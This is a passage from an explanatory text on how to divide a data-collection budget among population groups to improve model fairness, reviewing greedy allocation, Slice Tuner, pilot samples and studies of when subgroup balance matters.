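A small amount of blending is worthwhile here, because setting $p$ to 0.2 raises A's error by about 0.1 points and lowers B's by 4. A's error would rise more if A were a small minority, because few of the population draws would then come from A. If A were 10% of the population, setting $p$ to 0.5 would raise its error by 0.7 points instead of 0.3.

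Too much blending can also keep the model from reaching the min-max solution. Shekhar and colleagues show this for a similar coin flip, in a simulation where the min-max solution gives the easier group about 23% of the data. If half the draws come from an evenly split population, the easier group gets at least about 25%, so the harder group's error stays too high however many labels the builder buys.

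On real data, the trade-off between the worst-off group's loss and the overall loss may be small. When Abernethy et al. varied $p$ on the hospital records, both losses stayed within a very small range.

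## Can the best mix be found while data are being collected?

Under performance parity sampling, the next batch goes to the group with the lowest score, even if that group would gain almost nothing from it. Cai and colleagues also collect data in batches, but send each batch to the group where it should raise utility most. Under some conditions, this *greedy algorithm* finds the best allocation without knowing the learning curves in advance. In practice, the builder has to estimate the value of the next batch from noisy measurements. The experiments below suggest that this works fairly well over several rounds, and that a plan based on one small pilot can go badly wrong.

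### The greedy algorithm

At each step, the builder estimates how much utility would rise if the next $s$ dollars went to each group, and spends them on the group with the highest estimate. In symbols, the builder chooses

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \hat{U}\left(n_1, \dots, n_k + \frac{s}{c_k}, \dots, n_K\right),$$

where $\hat{U}$ is the builder's current estimate of utility. Every group competes for the same sum of money, which buys fewer examples from an expensive group, so the algorithm takes prices into account automatically. It also counts the benefit of one group's data to the others. It doesn't need the whole learning curve, only the slope at the current allocation.

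In the satellite case, suppose the builder starts with no images and spends 100 dollars at a time. By the paper's formula, the first 100 dollars would add 26.4 to the sum of the four scores if spent in Country 1 or 4, 23.5 in Country 2 and 18.7 in Country 3. If the builder picks Country 1, the next 100 dollars would add 11.9 in Country 4, 10.9 in Country 1, 9.4 in Country 2 and 6.7 in Country 3, so the builder spends it in Country 4. The purchases keep alternating between Countries 1 and 4, and after ten batches the builder reaches the best-average allocation, (500, 0, 0, 500).

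### Why greedy buying can be optimal

Cai and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm finds the best allocation it could possibly reach with batches of $s$ dollars, if three conditions hold:

- The learning curves rise with diminishing returns (they are *concave*).
- Utility is a weighted sum of the groups' performances.
- The gain from a group's next batch doesn't depend on how much data the builder has from other groups. This is true if each group has its own model.

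The satellite example without transfer, where an image from one group does not improve another group's score, meets all three conditions. This table shows how much each 100-dollar batch adds to the sum of the scores.

| Batch | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Second | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Third | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
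| Fourth | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Because of the third condition, these numbers stay the same whatever else the builder buys, so the utility of an allocation is the sum of its entries in the table. The builder can buy ten batches with 1,000 dollars, so no allocation can have a higher utility than the sum of the ten highest entries. Because returns diminish, the entries fall down each column, and the best remaining batch is always the next one in some column. The greedy algorithm buys that batch every time, so it ends up with the ten highest entries.

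Here the batches are three each from Countries 1 and 4 and two each from Countries 2 and 3, which gives 300, 200, 100 and 300 images from Countries 1 to 4 respectively. The average score is 13.66, compared with 13.69 if the builder could divide the money exactly as desired.

The proof shows that the method can fail without diminishing returns. If a model learned nothing about a group from its first 300 examples and a lot from the next 100, the first batches would look worthless and the builder might never collect the useful ones. The second condition matters less because, with separate models, the same argument works for the sum of the logarithms of the scores, as long as every group starts with a score above zero.

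Survey statisticians have a similar result. Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, considers an audit in which the auditor can guess the relative costs of checking different types of record, but not how many records the budget will cover. Kadane's solution is a list that starts with one record from each stratum, then ranks every further record by how much it reduces the variance per dollar. The auditor works down the list until the money runs out. If the reduction per dollar falls with each extra record from a stratum, then wherever the auditor stops, no other sample that costs the same or less has a lower variance.

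This holds when the budget runs out exactly at a point on the list. If the budget falls between two points, the leftover money can matter, as in Wright's 55-dollar example. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by making every batch cost the same.

The auditor can write the whole list in advance because the gain from another record depends only on the size and variance of its stratum. If the variances are unknown, the order has to depend on the data as they come in. For this case, Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, study an algorithm that chooses the next group using the highest plausible value of each group's variance. Choosing the order is harder still when the data will train a model, because no simple formula links a group's variance to how much its next hundred labels will improve the model.

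### What if data from one group help another?

Most of the examples so far break the third condition because they use one model for every group. The greedy algorithm can then take samples early on that would have been better taken from another group.

Suppose a builder wants to map Countries A and B and can also buy images from Country C, which nobody needs to map. An image from A or B counts as one image for its own country and zero for the other. An image from C counts as 0.45 of an image for each. As before, a country's score is the square root of its image count. The budget covers 200 images.

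The best plan is to buy 100 images each from A and B, for a total score of 20. But if the builder buys in batches of 100, the first batch from C adds 13.4, while the first from A or B adds only 10. A builder following the greedy algorithm therefore buys both batches from C, for a total of 19.0. With batches of 10, the builder buys only 20 images from C before switching to A and B, and reaches 19.9. Smaller batches reduce the loss because the builder notices sooner that images from C no longer add the most to the score.

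Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on problems with 2 to 10 groups. They drew the prices, the utility weights and the value of each group's data to every other group at random between 0 and 1. Each group's score was either the square root or the logarithm of its effective number of examples. The average difference between the greedy solution and the optimum approached zero as the batches got smaller.

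This is encouraging, but all the tests used smooth curves with steady diminishing returns, and in none of them did data from one group hurt another. In Tae and Whang's face dataset, adding photos of white men made the model worse for most other groups. An average difference near zero could also hide a few bad cases. Cai and colleagues leave a proof for this wider class of problems to future work.

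### The simulation of genetic risk scores

A *polygenic risk score* estimates someone's risk of a disease from many genetic variants, each with a small effect. About 78% of the people in the studies behind these scores have European ancestry and 2% have African ancestry. Many scores predict less well for people of African descent. Cai and colleagues used a simulation to compare ways of choosing whom to study next.

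The simulation covered chromosome 20 for 200,000 people of European ancestry and 200,000 of African ancestry. The risk of an imaginary disease depended on 1,000 genetic variants, each given a random effect, and on a non-genetic component. The 5% of each population with the highest total risk got the disease.

The builder had a budget of 5,000 *case-control pairs*, each consisting of one person with the disease and one without. A pair cost the same for both ancestries. The builder started with 500 pairs from each ancestry and chose the other 4,000 in batches of 100. Each ancestry had its own model, so the theorem's third condition held.

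Performance was the value of using the model to decide whom to treat. Treatment cost 5 units per person and was worth 100 to anyone who would otherwise get the disease, so it was worthwhile for people with a risk above 5%. Because 5% of the population would get the disease, treating everyone would gain nothing on average. A perfect model would treat only that 5% and gain 95 for each, or 4.75 per member of the population.

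| Ancestry | Performance with 500 pairs | Performance with 5,000 pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 1.69 | 2.31 | 0.62 |
| European | 0.158 | 0.447 | 0.289 |

The African-ancestry model was better from the start and gained about twice as much from more data. Even with 5,000 pairs, the European-ancestry model reached only about 9% of the perfect score, compared with 49% for the African-ancestry model.

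Performance parity sampling therefore collected only European pairs. The European score could not exceed 0.447, so it was always below the African score of 1.69, and every batch went to the group that gained less. By the end, another European pair added almost nothing. The allocation wasn't on the *frontier*, the set of allocations where one group can do better only if the other does worse.

| Strategy | European pairs | African pairs | Result |
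|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 2,500 | 2,500 | On the frontier |
| Representative sampling (US census) | 3,300 | 700 | Small European gain and large African loss, compared with equal sampling |
| Performance parity | 4,500 | 500 | Off the frontier; African performance stays at its starting level |
| Greedy, weighted by population | Fewer than representative | More than representative | Better than representative for African ancestry and on the weighted total |
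| Greedy, equal weights | Fewer again | More again | Higher African performance than with population weights |
| Greedy, African weight of 1.5 | Similar to equal weights | Similar to equal weights | Almost the same as equal weights |

The most useful comparison is between representative sampling and the greedy algorithm with population weights. Both use the same census shares, but representative sampling uses them to divide the data, while the greedy algorithm uses them to weight the results. The greedy algorithm collected more African pairs than representative sampling did, because their higher gain per pair partly made up for the smaller population. The paper shows the greedy results only in a graph, so the exact allocations are unclear. Cai and colleagues also varied the ratio of the two weights from 1/1,000 to 1,000 and found that the algorithm stayed close to the frontier, with small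 losses from noise.

The printed allocation for representative sampling, 3,300 and 700, adds up to 4,000 instead of 5,000. These numbers may include only the pairs collected after the starting sample, which would make the totals 3,800 and 1,200, or they may be a mistake. Either way, most of the data would come from people of European ancestry.

The simulation tests whether the algorithm can follow unknown learning curves using noisy estimates, and it did this well. The simulation doesn't test how the algorithm handles prices, because both ancestries cost the same. The results also aren't a basis for advice about genetic studies, because Cai and colleagues deliberately chose the variants that were most common in the African-ancestry population relative to the European one, which made the disease easier to predict for people of African ancestry. Real risk scores usually predict less well for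 them, so parity sampling might buy mostly African-ancestry samples, which could be a good choice.

### How can a builder estimate the value of the next batch?

In the simulation, Cai and colleagues recorded each model's performance after every purchase and fitted a straight line through the last five measurements. The slope of this line estimates the gain per extra pair. Using more measurements would reduce the noise, but the older ones come from a steeper part of the curve and would make the next batch look too valuable.

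For each group, the algorithm then draws a random number from a normal distribution centred on the estimated slope, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error and values below zero excluded. It buys from the group with the highest draw, after allowing for weights and prices. Suppose the next batch is expected to add 1.0 points for group A, with a standard error of 0.2, and 0.6 points for group B, with a standard error of 0.6. The algorithm would still choose B about 31% of the time. This randomness keeps a few unlucky measurements from permanently excluding a group, which is also the purpose of the optimism in Shekhar and colleagues' method.

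The slopes can be very hard to measure. In the simulation, performance for people of African ancestry rose by an average of only 0.014 per batch, less than 1% of its level. The held-out test set had 100,000 people of each ancestry, far more than a builder with a budget of 5,000 pairs could normally collect.

With 500 test examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If the errors in five successive measurements were independent, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.6 points per batch, so a group that gained half a point per batch would be hard to distinguish from one that gained nothing. Reusing the same test examples cancels some of this noise, but chance differences between training runs add to it.

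This makes batch size a tradeoff. Small batches keep the algorithm close to the best allocation, but they require more retraining and produce changes that are harder for the builder to detect. Cai and colleagues considered training several models at each step, on random resamples of the data, to get better estimates, but this took too much computation for polygenic scores.

### Fitting the whole curve

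Tae and Whang take another approach in their system, Slice Tuner, which fits a complete learning curve for each group and calculates how much data to buy for all the groups at once. They assume that a group's loss follows a power law, $b_k n_k^{-a_k}$, and estimate $a_k$ and $b_k$ by training models on random subsets of the data already collected. Larger subsets count more in the fit because their results are less noisy, and the final curve is an average of five fits.

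The system then chooses the purchases that minimise

$$\sum_k b_k n_k^{-a_k} + \lambda \sum_k \max\left\{0,\ \frac{b_k n_k^{-a_k}}{A} - 1\right\}$$

within the budget, where $n_k$ is the number of examples after the purchase and $A$ is the average loss. The first part is the total predicted loss. The second is a penalty for each group whose loss is above average, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. On a set of clothing photos, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 reduced the average gap between a group's loss and the overall loss from 0.160 to 0.112, but raised the loss itself from 0.284 to 0.317.

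Tae and Whang compared their method with buying the same amount of data from every group. The table shows the results when all groups started with the same amount of data. The gap is again the average difference between a group's loss and the overall loss. Lower is better in every column.

| Dataset and groups | Budget | Loss at the start | Loss: equal | Loss: Slice Tuner | Gap: equal | Gap: Slice Tuner |
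|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: 10 types of clothing | 3,000 | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Mixed-MNIST: 20 types of clothing and digits | 3,000 | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| UTKFace: 8 combinations of race and gender | 3,000 | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Adult: 4 combinations of race and gender | 300 | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

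Slice Tuner did better on both measures in all four datasets, but most of the reduction in loss came from simply having more data. On the clothing photos, buying equal amounts of data for each group achieved about 90% of Slice Tuner's improvement. The difference in loss on the face photos is small enough to be due to chance. The benefit looks larger when measured by the number of labels needed to reach a given loss, because the learning curves are flat by this point. On Mixed-MNIST, buying equally required a budget 15–100% larger to reach the same loss.

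The face photos are the most realistic test because Tae and Whang had online workers find new photos, at unequal costs, instead of drawing them from an existing dataset.

Gains may be smaller on other tasks, because in most of these datasets the groups overlap with the answers the model has to choose between. In the first two, each group is itself an answer, such as "shirt" or "shoe". The face model predicts race, which is part of how the groups are defined. More photos of a group then give the model more examples of that answer, which makes the group's own data unusually important. The groups are separate from the answers only in the Adult data, where the model predicts income, and there the loss fell by just 0.004 more than under equal purchases.

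### Why several rounds are safer than one

The fitted curves can be wrong, particularly when one group's data change the results for another. Tae and Whang therefore limit how far each round of purchases can shift the balance between groups, and refit the curves before the next round.

Their limit applies to the *imbalance ratio*, the size of the largest group divided by the size of the smallest. In one example, two groups have 10 examples each, and the fitted curves suggest buying 10 more for the first and 40 more for the second. This would raise the imbalance ratio from 1 to 2.5. If the limit allows an increase of only 1 in the first round, the builder buys half as many, 5 and 20, and then checks whether most of the money should still go to the second group.

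The table compares spending the whole budget of 6,000 at once with spending it over four or five rounds.

| Dataset | Measure | No new data | One round | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Loss | 0.423 | 0.327 | 0.302 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Largest gap | 0.617 | 0.542 | 0.319 |
| Mixed-MNIST | Loss | 0.299 | 0.266 | 0.227 |
| Mixed-MNIST | Largest gap | 0.691 | 1.169 | 0.398 |

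On Mixed-MNIST, buying images in a single round left the largest gap much wider than buying none. One group received no images in that round, presumably because its first curve made new images look useless, but it received 1,225 when the builder bought in several rounds.

The method can still help when the first estimates are poor. Tae and Whang started another test with only 30 images for each type of clothing, which gave visibly noisy curves. After 500 new images were added, the loss was 0.475, compared with 0.508 when they bought the same number of each type. The curves only had to show which groups would gain more than others.

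Changing the size of one group at a time means retraining many models, which is slow. Tae and Whang save time by taking the same percentage of every group, training one model, and using it to add a point to every group's curve. In one test with ten groups, this cut the computing time from about five and a half hours to half an hour, with almost the same results.

### How much can a pilot sample tell the builder?

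A builder who can't collect data in several rounds might run a small pilot and use it to plan one large round of collection. Rolf and colleagues tested this on book reviews. They fitted their power-law model to a pilot of 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, then calculated the mix that should give the lowest error for the worse-served genre. They trained a model on a new dataset with this mix, and repeated the procedure with ten different pilots.

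| Size of the new dataset | Share of history suggested by the ten pilots | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% to 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% to 5% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% to 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% to 82% | 7% |

At the largest size, the dataset recommended from one pilot had about one history review, and the one from another had almost 33,000. The best mix had about 2,800. The pilots came from the same pool of reviews and used the same method, so the difference was due to chance.

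At all four sizes, though, the suggested mixes gave a lower average error for the worse-served genre than equal or representative sampling did, without raising the population error. But a builder runs only one pilot, and the results at 40,000 reviews varied a lot. Rolf and colleagues advise treating the suggested mix as one signal among many, especially if the new dataset will be much larger than the pilot.

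Their test also favored the method in one respect. They measured the pilot models on a held-out set of 25,000 reviews, five times the size of the pilot, and used the same set to judge the final models. A builder with only 5,000 labels would have to keep some back for testing, so the fitted curves would be noisier.

### A test with real robots

In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on robot arms that learn tasks from human demonstrations. The groups are conditions instead of people, such as lighting, camera position or table height. A robot trained under only one kind of lighting may fail under another, and each demonstration takes a person's time.

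To draw a learning curve for one condition or a pair of conditions, they removed the corresponding demonstrations from the existing data, added them back in stages, and trained a new model at each stage. They fitted a power law to the success rates, often using only four points, and used the whole budget for the pair of conditions with the highest predicted gain. The table shows average success rates on five simulated tasks.

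| Strategy | 20 new demonstrations | 100 new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted gain | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Worst condition | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equal numbers | 48.1% | 55.4% |

Choosing by predicted gain beat choosing the worst condition by 4 to 8 percentage points. The lead varied widely between tasks. With 100 new demonstrations, it was 17 points on one peg-insertion task and almost zero on one where the robot had to pull a cube with a tool. On a simple pick-and-place task, all the conditions mattered about equally, and spreading the budget over them gave a 70% success rate, compared with 62% for concentrating it.

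Zha and colleagues report success rates up to 26 percentage points above the best alternative on real robots, in tasks such as folding towels and putting a computer mouse in a drawer. They tested each model only about 15 times on the real robots, so 26 points is about four more successes. The simulated results are more reliable because each model had roughly 4,000 trials.

These experiments support using the expected gain instead of the current score. They are weaker evidence of how well this would work for groups of people, where the builder can't create a new example by moving a lamp. Every demonstration also counted equally towards the budget, so the experiments didn't test what happens when some examples cost more than others.

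### When is adaptive allocation worth it?

Adaptive allocation can beat a good fixed rule only if the groups differ in how much they gain per dollar. If they are similar, as in the pick-and-place task, the builder pays for the measurements and still spends roughly equally on each group. The builder also needs to decide beforehand how much each group's performance matters, because a slope only predicts how fast a score will rise.

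Collection must happen in rounds, as with the parity rule, and the starting sample must be large enough that the model has begun to learn about every group. Tae and Whang found that a few dozen examples per group were enough for their image tasks, but harder tasks may need many more. New examples should also resemble the earlier ones from the same group. If the first hundred volunteers are easy to reach and the next hundred are not, the slope estimated from the first hundred may not predict the gain from the next.

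The largest hidden cost is validation data. Tae and Whang kept 500 validation examples for every group and didn't charge them to the budget. That is 10,000 images for the 20 groups in Mixed-MNIST, whereas buying equal numbers of images for each group would take only 450 to 3,000 extra images to match Slice Tuner's results on a budget of 3,000. A builder who had to buy the validation images just to choose the mix would do better to spend the money on training data. But many builders need to measure each group's performance before releasing a model anyway, so most of this cost is already part of their projects.

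Some builders don't know which group each example belongs to, or aren't allowed to record it. *Fairness Without Harm* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs group membership only for a small validation set. The builder starts with a pool of unlabelled examples and guesses a label for each. The algorithm estimates how a small training step on each example would change the model's accuracy and fairness on the validation set. It selects the examples that should improve fairness most without reducing accuracy, obtains their true labels, and rejects the updated model if its accuracy falls too far. This only works if the builder already has the unlabelled examples, so it could help choose which stored images to label, but not which villages to survey.

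For a survey with a single round, a pilot can still show whether a model improves much faster on one group than on another. The book-review pilots gave widely different results, so it would be sensible to start from a fixed rule, move only part of the way towards the mix the pilot suggests, and set a minimum for every group. The builder then gets some of the benefit of an accurate pilot without the risk that a misleading one leaves a group with a single example.

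## Does changing the group mix always change how well a group is served?

All three rules set the group mix, which is only worth doing if a group's own examples help it more than other examples would. In several experiments, a model did about as well on a group whether the group supplied all of the new training data or none of it. In others, leaving a group out lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The mix seems to matter most when the model has to treat the groups differently to get the right answers, although the evidence for this is fairly limited.

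### Eleven mixes on four datasets

Alloula, Jones and colleagues ran the broadest test in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, which first appeared in December 2025. They took models that had already had some training and trained them further (*fine-tuning*) on 11 mixes of two groups. They raised one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the total number of examples the same.

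The models had to tell odd digits from even ones, find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, identify malignant skin lesions and detect toxic online comments. Alloula and colleagues divided each dataset in several ways, such as by the patient's sex or the type of X-ray machine, and included a random split for comparison. They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the data. The slopes ran from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group's share goes from 0% to 100%.

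The table shows the average slope for each pair of groups on the three real-world tasks, in percentage points.

| Data | Fine-tuning examples | Change in accuracy as a group's share rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 22,353 | Frontal or side view 3.4; portable or fixed scanner 2.6; age 0.9; sex 0.4; race −0.3; random split 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | 3,184 | Source of the images 12.9; place on the body 8.2; sex 5.8; age 4.9; random split −1.0 |
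| Online comments | 24,000 | Mentions sexual orientation 9.4; race 3.7; religion 3.1; gender 2.3; year of comment 1.3; random split 0.8 |

By these slopes, raising one sex's share of the chest X-rays from 20% to 50% would change its accuracy by about 0.1 points. The same change for a source of skin images would be worth about 4 points. (As noted earlier, the effect is stronger near 0% and 100%.)

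Because the total amount of data stayed the same, a slope of zero means that an example from the other group was as useful to the group as one of its own. More data could still help. A zero slope corresponds to $\sigma_g = 0$ in the error formula of Rolf and colleagues.

The demographic mix can matter. Changing the mix of sexes or ages made little difference for chest X-rays but shifted results by 5 or 6 points for skin lesions. One possible reason is that there were far fewer skin images. When Alloula and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiments with less data, the mix mattered slightly more. A builder who can afford only 1,000 labels should therefore be careful about relying on the flat X-ray results.

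Other work on chest X-rays also suggests that the sex mix does not explain well why models perform differently for men and women. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained models on three ratios of women to men. If the mix alone caused the gap, whichever sex was in the majority should have had better results, but in most cases it didn't. For collapsed lungs, one dataset gave better results for men at every ratio, so buying more X-rays of women would not have closed the gap there. Another dataset reversed the pattern.

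### Why would some groups need their own data?

Alloula and colleagues found that a group does not consistently gain most from its own data when it was scarce in the earlier training, when the model starts out bad at serving it, or when its proportion of positive cases is unusual. For example, X-rays showing support devices were scarce in the earlier training, but increasing their share barely improved the model's performance on them.

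Their detailed results support the second explanation more than their summary does. In two of the three real-world datasets, a group's starting accuracy was significantly correlated with how much its own data helped (0.52 for X-rays and 0.93 for comments). In both, the groups that the model initially served worse tended to gain more, which is some support for performance parity sampling. There was no such pattern for skin lesions.

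Alloula and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how the model represents each group, which they call the *latent separation hypothesis*. Before a neural network gives an answer, it turns the input into a list of numbers, called a *representation*. Their chest X-ray model uses 1,024 numbers per image. If healthy lungs produce similar numbers in men and women, and diseased lungs do too, a rule learned from men should also work for women. If side views produce very different numbers from frontal views, the model may need examples of both.

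Alloula and colleagues coloured digits red or green and compared two groupings, by colour and by whether the digit was below five. Colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd, and the model represented red and green digits almost as similarly as two random groups. Its representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart. Fine-tuning on red digits alone barely affected accuracy on green ones, but accuracy on low digits fell sharply when the training data contained few of them.

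They also prove a limit on how much the mix can matter. Let $Z$ be the representation, $Y$ the right answer and $A$ the group. The proof measures the difference between groups by *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap in probability that the groups give to any set of representations. Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each answer $y$:

$$\max_S \left| P(Z \in S \mid Y=y, A=1) - P(Z \in S \mid Y=y, A=0) \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

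Now fine-tune only the last layer of the network, once on each of two mixes. The two resulting models satisfy

$$\left| \text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a \right| \le 2\varepsilon + \left| \text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}'' \right|,$$

where $\text{Acc}'_a$ and $\text{Acc}''_a$ are their accuracies for group $a$, and $\text{Acc}'$ and $\text{Acc}''$ are their overall accuracies. In words, changing the mix can't change a group's accuracy by more than twice the distance between the groups, plus any change in overall accuracy.

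The proof starts from the last layer, which divides all possible representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. The model's accuracy on sick patients is the proportion of them whose representations fall in the "yes" region. If the two groups' representations differ by at most $\varepsilon$, each model's accuracy on sick patients in either group is within $\varepsilon$ of its accuracy on all sick patients. Comparing two models involves one such margin for each, or $2\varepsilon$ in total.

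### How good is this explanation?

A builder can't learn much from the theorem alone. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 0.2 points, a group's accuracy could still change by up to 10.2 points. When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, the largest average slope on the real-world datasets was 2 points, far below what the theorem would allow. A builder also can't conclude that the mix has a large effect when representations differ, because the theorem only guarantees a limited effect when they are similar.

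The distance between groups is also hard to measure. Alloula and colleagues compared the groups on each number in the representation separately, then averaged the distances. Two groups could look the same on every number separately and still differ in how the numbers combine, so a small measured distance doesn't prove that $\varepsilon$ is small. But small samples make groups look more different than they are, which was a problem for the skin images, where the smallest group had only 60.

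The experiments give better support. Groupings with larger distances were more sensitive to the mix, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch. Correlations near the lower end are weak, and each is based on few groupings. The skin lesion data had only five groupings, so a correlation there must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

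They also tried the idea on two general radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. In both models, representations differed most between views and between imaging procedures, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the data by view or procedure raised the groups' average accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race did little. But they reused the chest X-ray dataset from the earlier experiments, where view and procedure had already mattered most, so this isn't a fully independent check.

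In a final test, Alloula and colleagues trained an X-ray model to represent the groups more similarly. The distance between the groups' representations fell by 13%, and the average effect of the mix fell from 1 point to zero, which suggests that the separation is a cause of the effect. However, overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, a much bigger loss than the 1-point effect that the training removed, so this method is a poor substitute for collecting balanced data.

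All the groupings divided the data into only two groups, some of them very broad. Even if changing the mix of white and non-white patients has little effect on performance for either group, a smaller group within "non-white" could still need its own data. The main experiments also kept the total number of examples fixed, replacing examples from one group with examples from the other, whereas many builders add new data to what they have.

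### Adding patients from other hospitals

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied the effects of adding data, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its records, added another 1,000 from one of the 12 hospitals, and compared accuracy on 400 test records before and after.

Raising a racial group's share of the data did not reliably improve the model's accuracy for that group. With logistic regression, the relationship wasn't statistically significant for any group. Adding only the group's own records, and adding more of them, didn't reliably help either, and neither did choosing the hospital whose patients most resembled the test patients. A model based on decision trees gave similar results. With a neural network for time-series data, however, all three strategies helped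 Black patients but not the other groups.

The choice of hospital could still matter a lot. This table shows the percentage-point change in logistic regression accuracy from adding 1,000 records, averaged over the hospitals.

| Group | Best hospital to add | Median | Worst hospital to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

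Some of this spread is probably luck, since noise alone will usually spread out the best and worst of 12 results. Several groups were also tiny. One hospital had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven, and one more mistake would lower accuracy for that group by about 15 points. The study is good evidence that giving a group a larger share of the data does not reliably help it, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

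Tan and colleagues ran a similar test on records from a Boston hospital, treating emergency, urgent and elective admissions as separate sources, and again found no significant link. Their tables appear to pair each group's change in share with a different group's change in accuracy, so the published correlations are unreliable. Pairing the figures for Black patients correctly gives a correlation of −0.25 over nine combinations, which still doesn't suggest that a larger share helped.

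A better predictor was the gap between how often the model predicted the outcome in a group and how often it occurred. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts only 4 deaths. It must have made at least 6 mistakes, so its accuracy can't exceed 94%. In general, if $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for patient $i$ and $y_i$ is the outcome,

$$\frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)\right| \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i| = 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

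When a new source narrowed this gap for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. Differences in outcome rates therefore partly explain why giving a group a larger share of the data can fail to help it. If many more patients die in the added hospital, the new records can skew the model's predictions, whatever the patients' race.

It is less clear how a builder would use this. The inequality guarantees some relationship between the gap and accuracy, so a correlation isn't very surprising. The builder also has to buy the new data and train a model before measuring the gap, and could measure accuracy at that point instead. Comparing death rates between hospitals before buying the data would be cheaper, but is only a rough substitute.

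Tan and colleagues also tried *calibration*, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs. They recommend combining it with a careful choice of data. Calibration improved several results, but it made the worst data choices even worse for Black patients (−5.9 points instead of −4.1) and patients in the "Other" category (−13.0 instead of −3.4).

### When extra data make the model worse

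The skin-lesion data used by Rolf and colleagues contain a clearer case of harm. The full training set had 16,965 images from several studies, including 7,401 from one called SONIC. The researchers trained one model on the full set and another without SONIC, then tested both on images from the other studies. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. It was 0.890 with SONIC and 0.905 without it.

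SONIC's images would have taken up 44% of the labelling budget if every label had cost the same, yet they made the model worse for patients in the other studies. All the SONIC lesions were benign, so the model couldn't learn from them what a malignant lesion looks like. Removing other studies with few malignant lesions could also improve results on studies with many. Rolf and colleagues suggest that differences in the proportion of malignant lesions may be part of the reason, which fits the intensive-care results. But removing a study generally made the model worse on images from that study, so SONIC's images would have been worth including if the model were going to be used on similar patients.

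The way a builder reaches a target mix can also cause harm. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) built training sets of 2,000 intensive-care patients in two ways. When they picked patients directly from the whole pool, giving a group a larger share helped that group or did it no harm. When they could choose only hospitals, and had to take the patients those hospitals supplied, raising the share of some ethnic or gender groups above its natural level made results worse for every group. The second method is closer to what many builders can do. It probably did worse because only a few hospitals can supply an unusual mix, so the training data varies less in other ways.

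### Equal numbers and equal exposure to error

Even if a builder collects the same number of examples from each group, a shortage of data can hurt one group more than another. Fallah and colleagues show why, using the example of a lender that has to use one linear model for everyone. With limited data, the lender's estimates of the coefficients will be slightly wrong. Both groups get the same wrong coefficients, but these lead to larger prediction errors in a group whose characteristics are more spread out.

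Suppose the model uses one characteristic, measured from a common baseline, and its coefficient is off by 0.1. If the characteristic's typical size is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, the typical prediction is off by 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B, which adds squared error of 0.01 and 0.04. Buying more data from either group reduces both figures, but B's stays four times A's whether the lender has 500 examples from each group or 900 from one and 100 from the other. If the typical size were the same in both groups, the expected added error would be the same, however unequal the sample.

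With several characteristics, the expected added error for group $g$ is $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_g M)$. $M$ describes the errors in the shared coefficients, and $\Sigma_g$ describes the size of the group's characteristics and how they vary together. The sample sizes appear only in $M$, which is the same for both groups. This exact result requires the lender to know $\Sigma_g$ already and to use the estimator that Fallah and colleagues recommend.

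These are averages over many possible datasets, but a lender has only one. Chance errors can move the model closer to what suits one group and further from what suits the other. With enough data, each group has close to an even chance of a lower error than under the intended compromise. Quadrupling the data cuts the average total loss to about a quarter, but only halves the typical shift between groups. A small overall loss can therefore accompany a larger change in how errors are divided between the groups, so the lender should check each group's results even if the sample is perfectly balanced.

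The lender in this example sets each group's importance separately from its sample size. In ordinary training every example counts once, so buying more examples from a group also gives that group's errors more weight. The extra weight matters little if one model suits both groups, but more if the groups need different models and the builder has to compromise between them.

### When has balancing helped?

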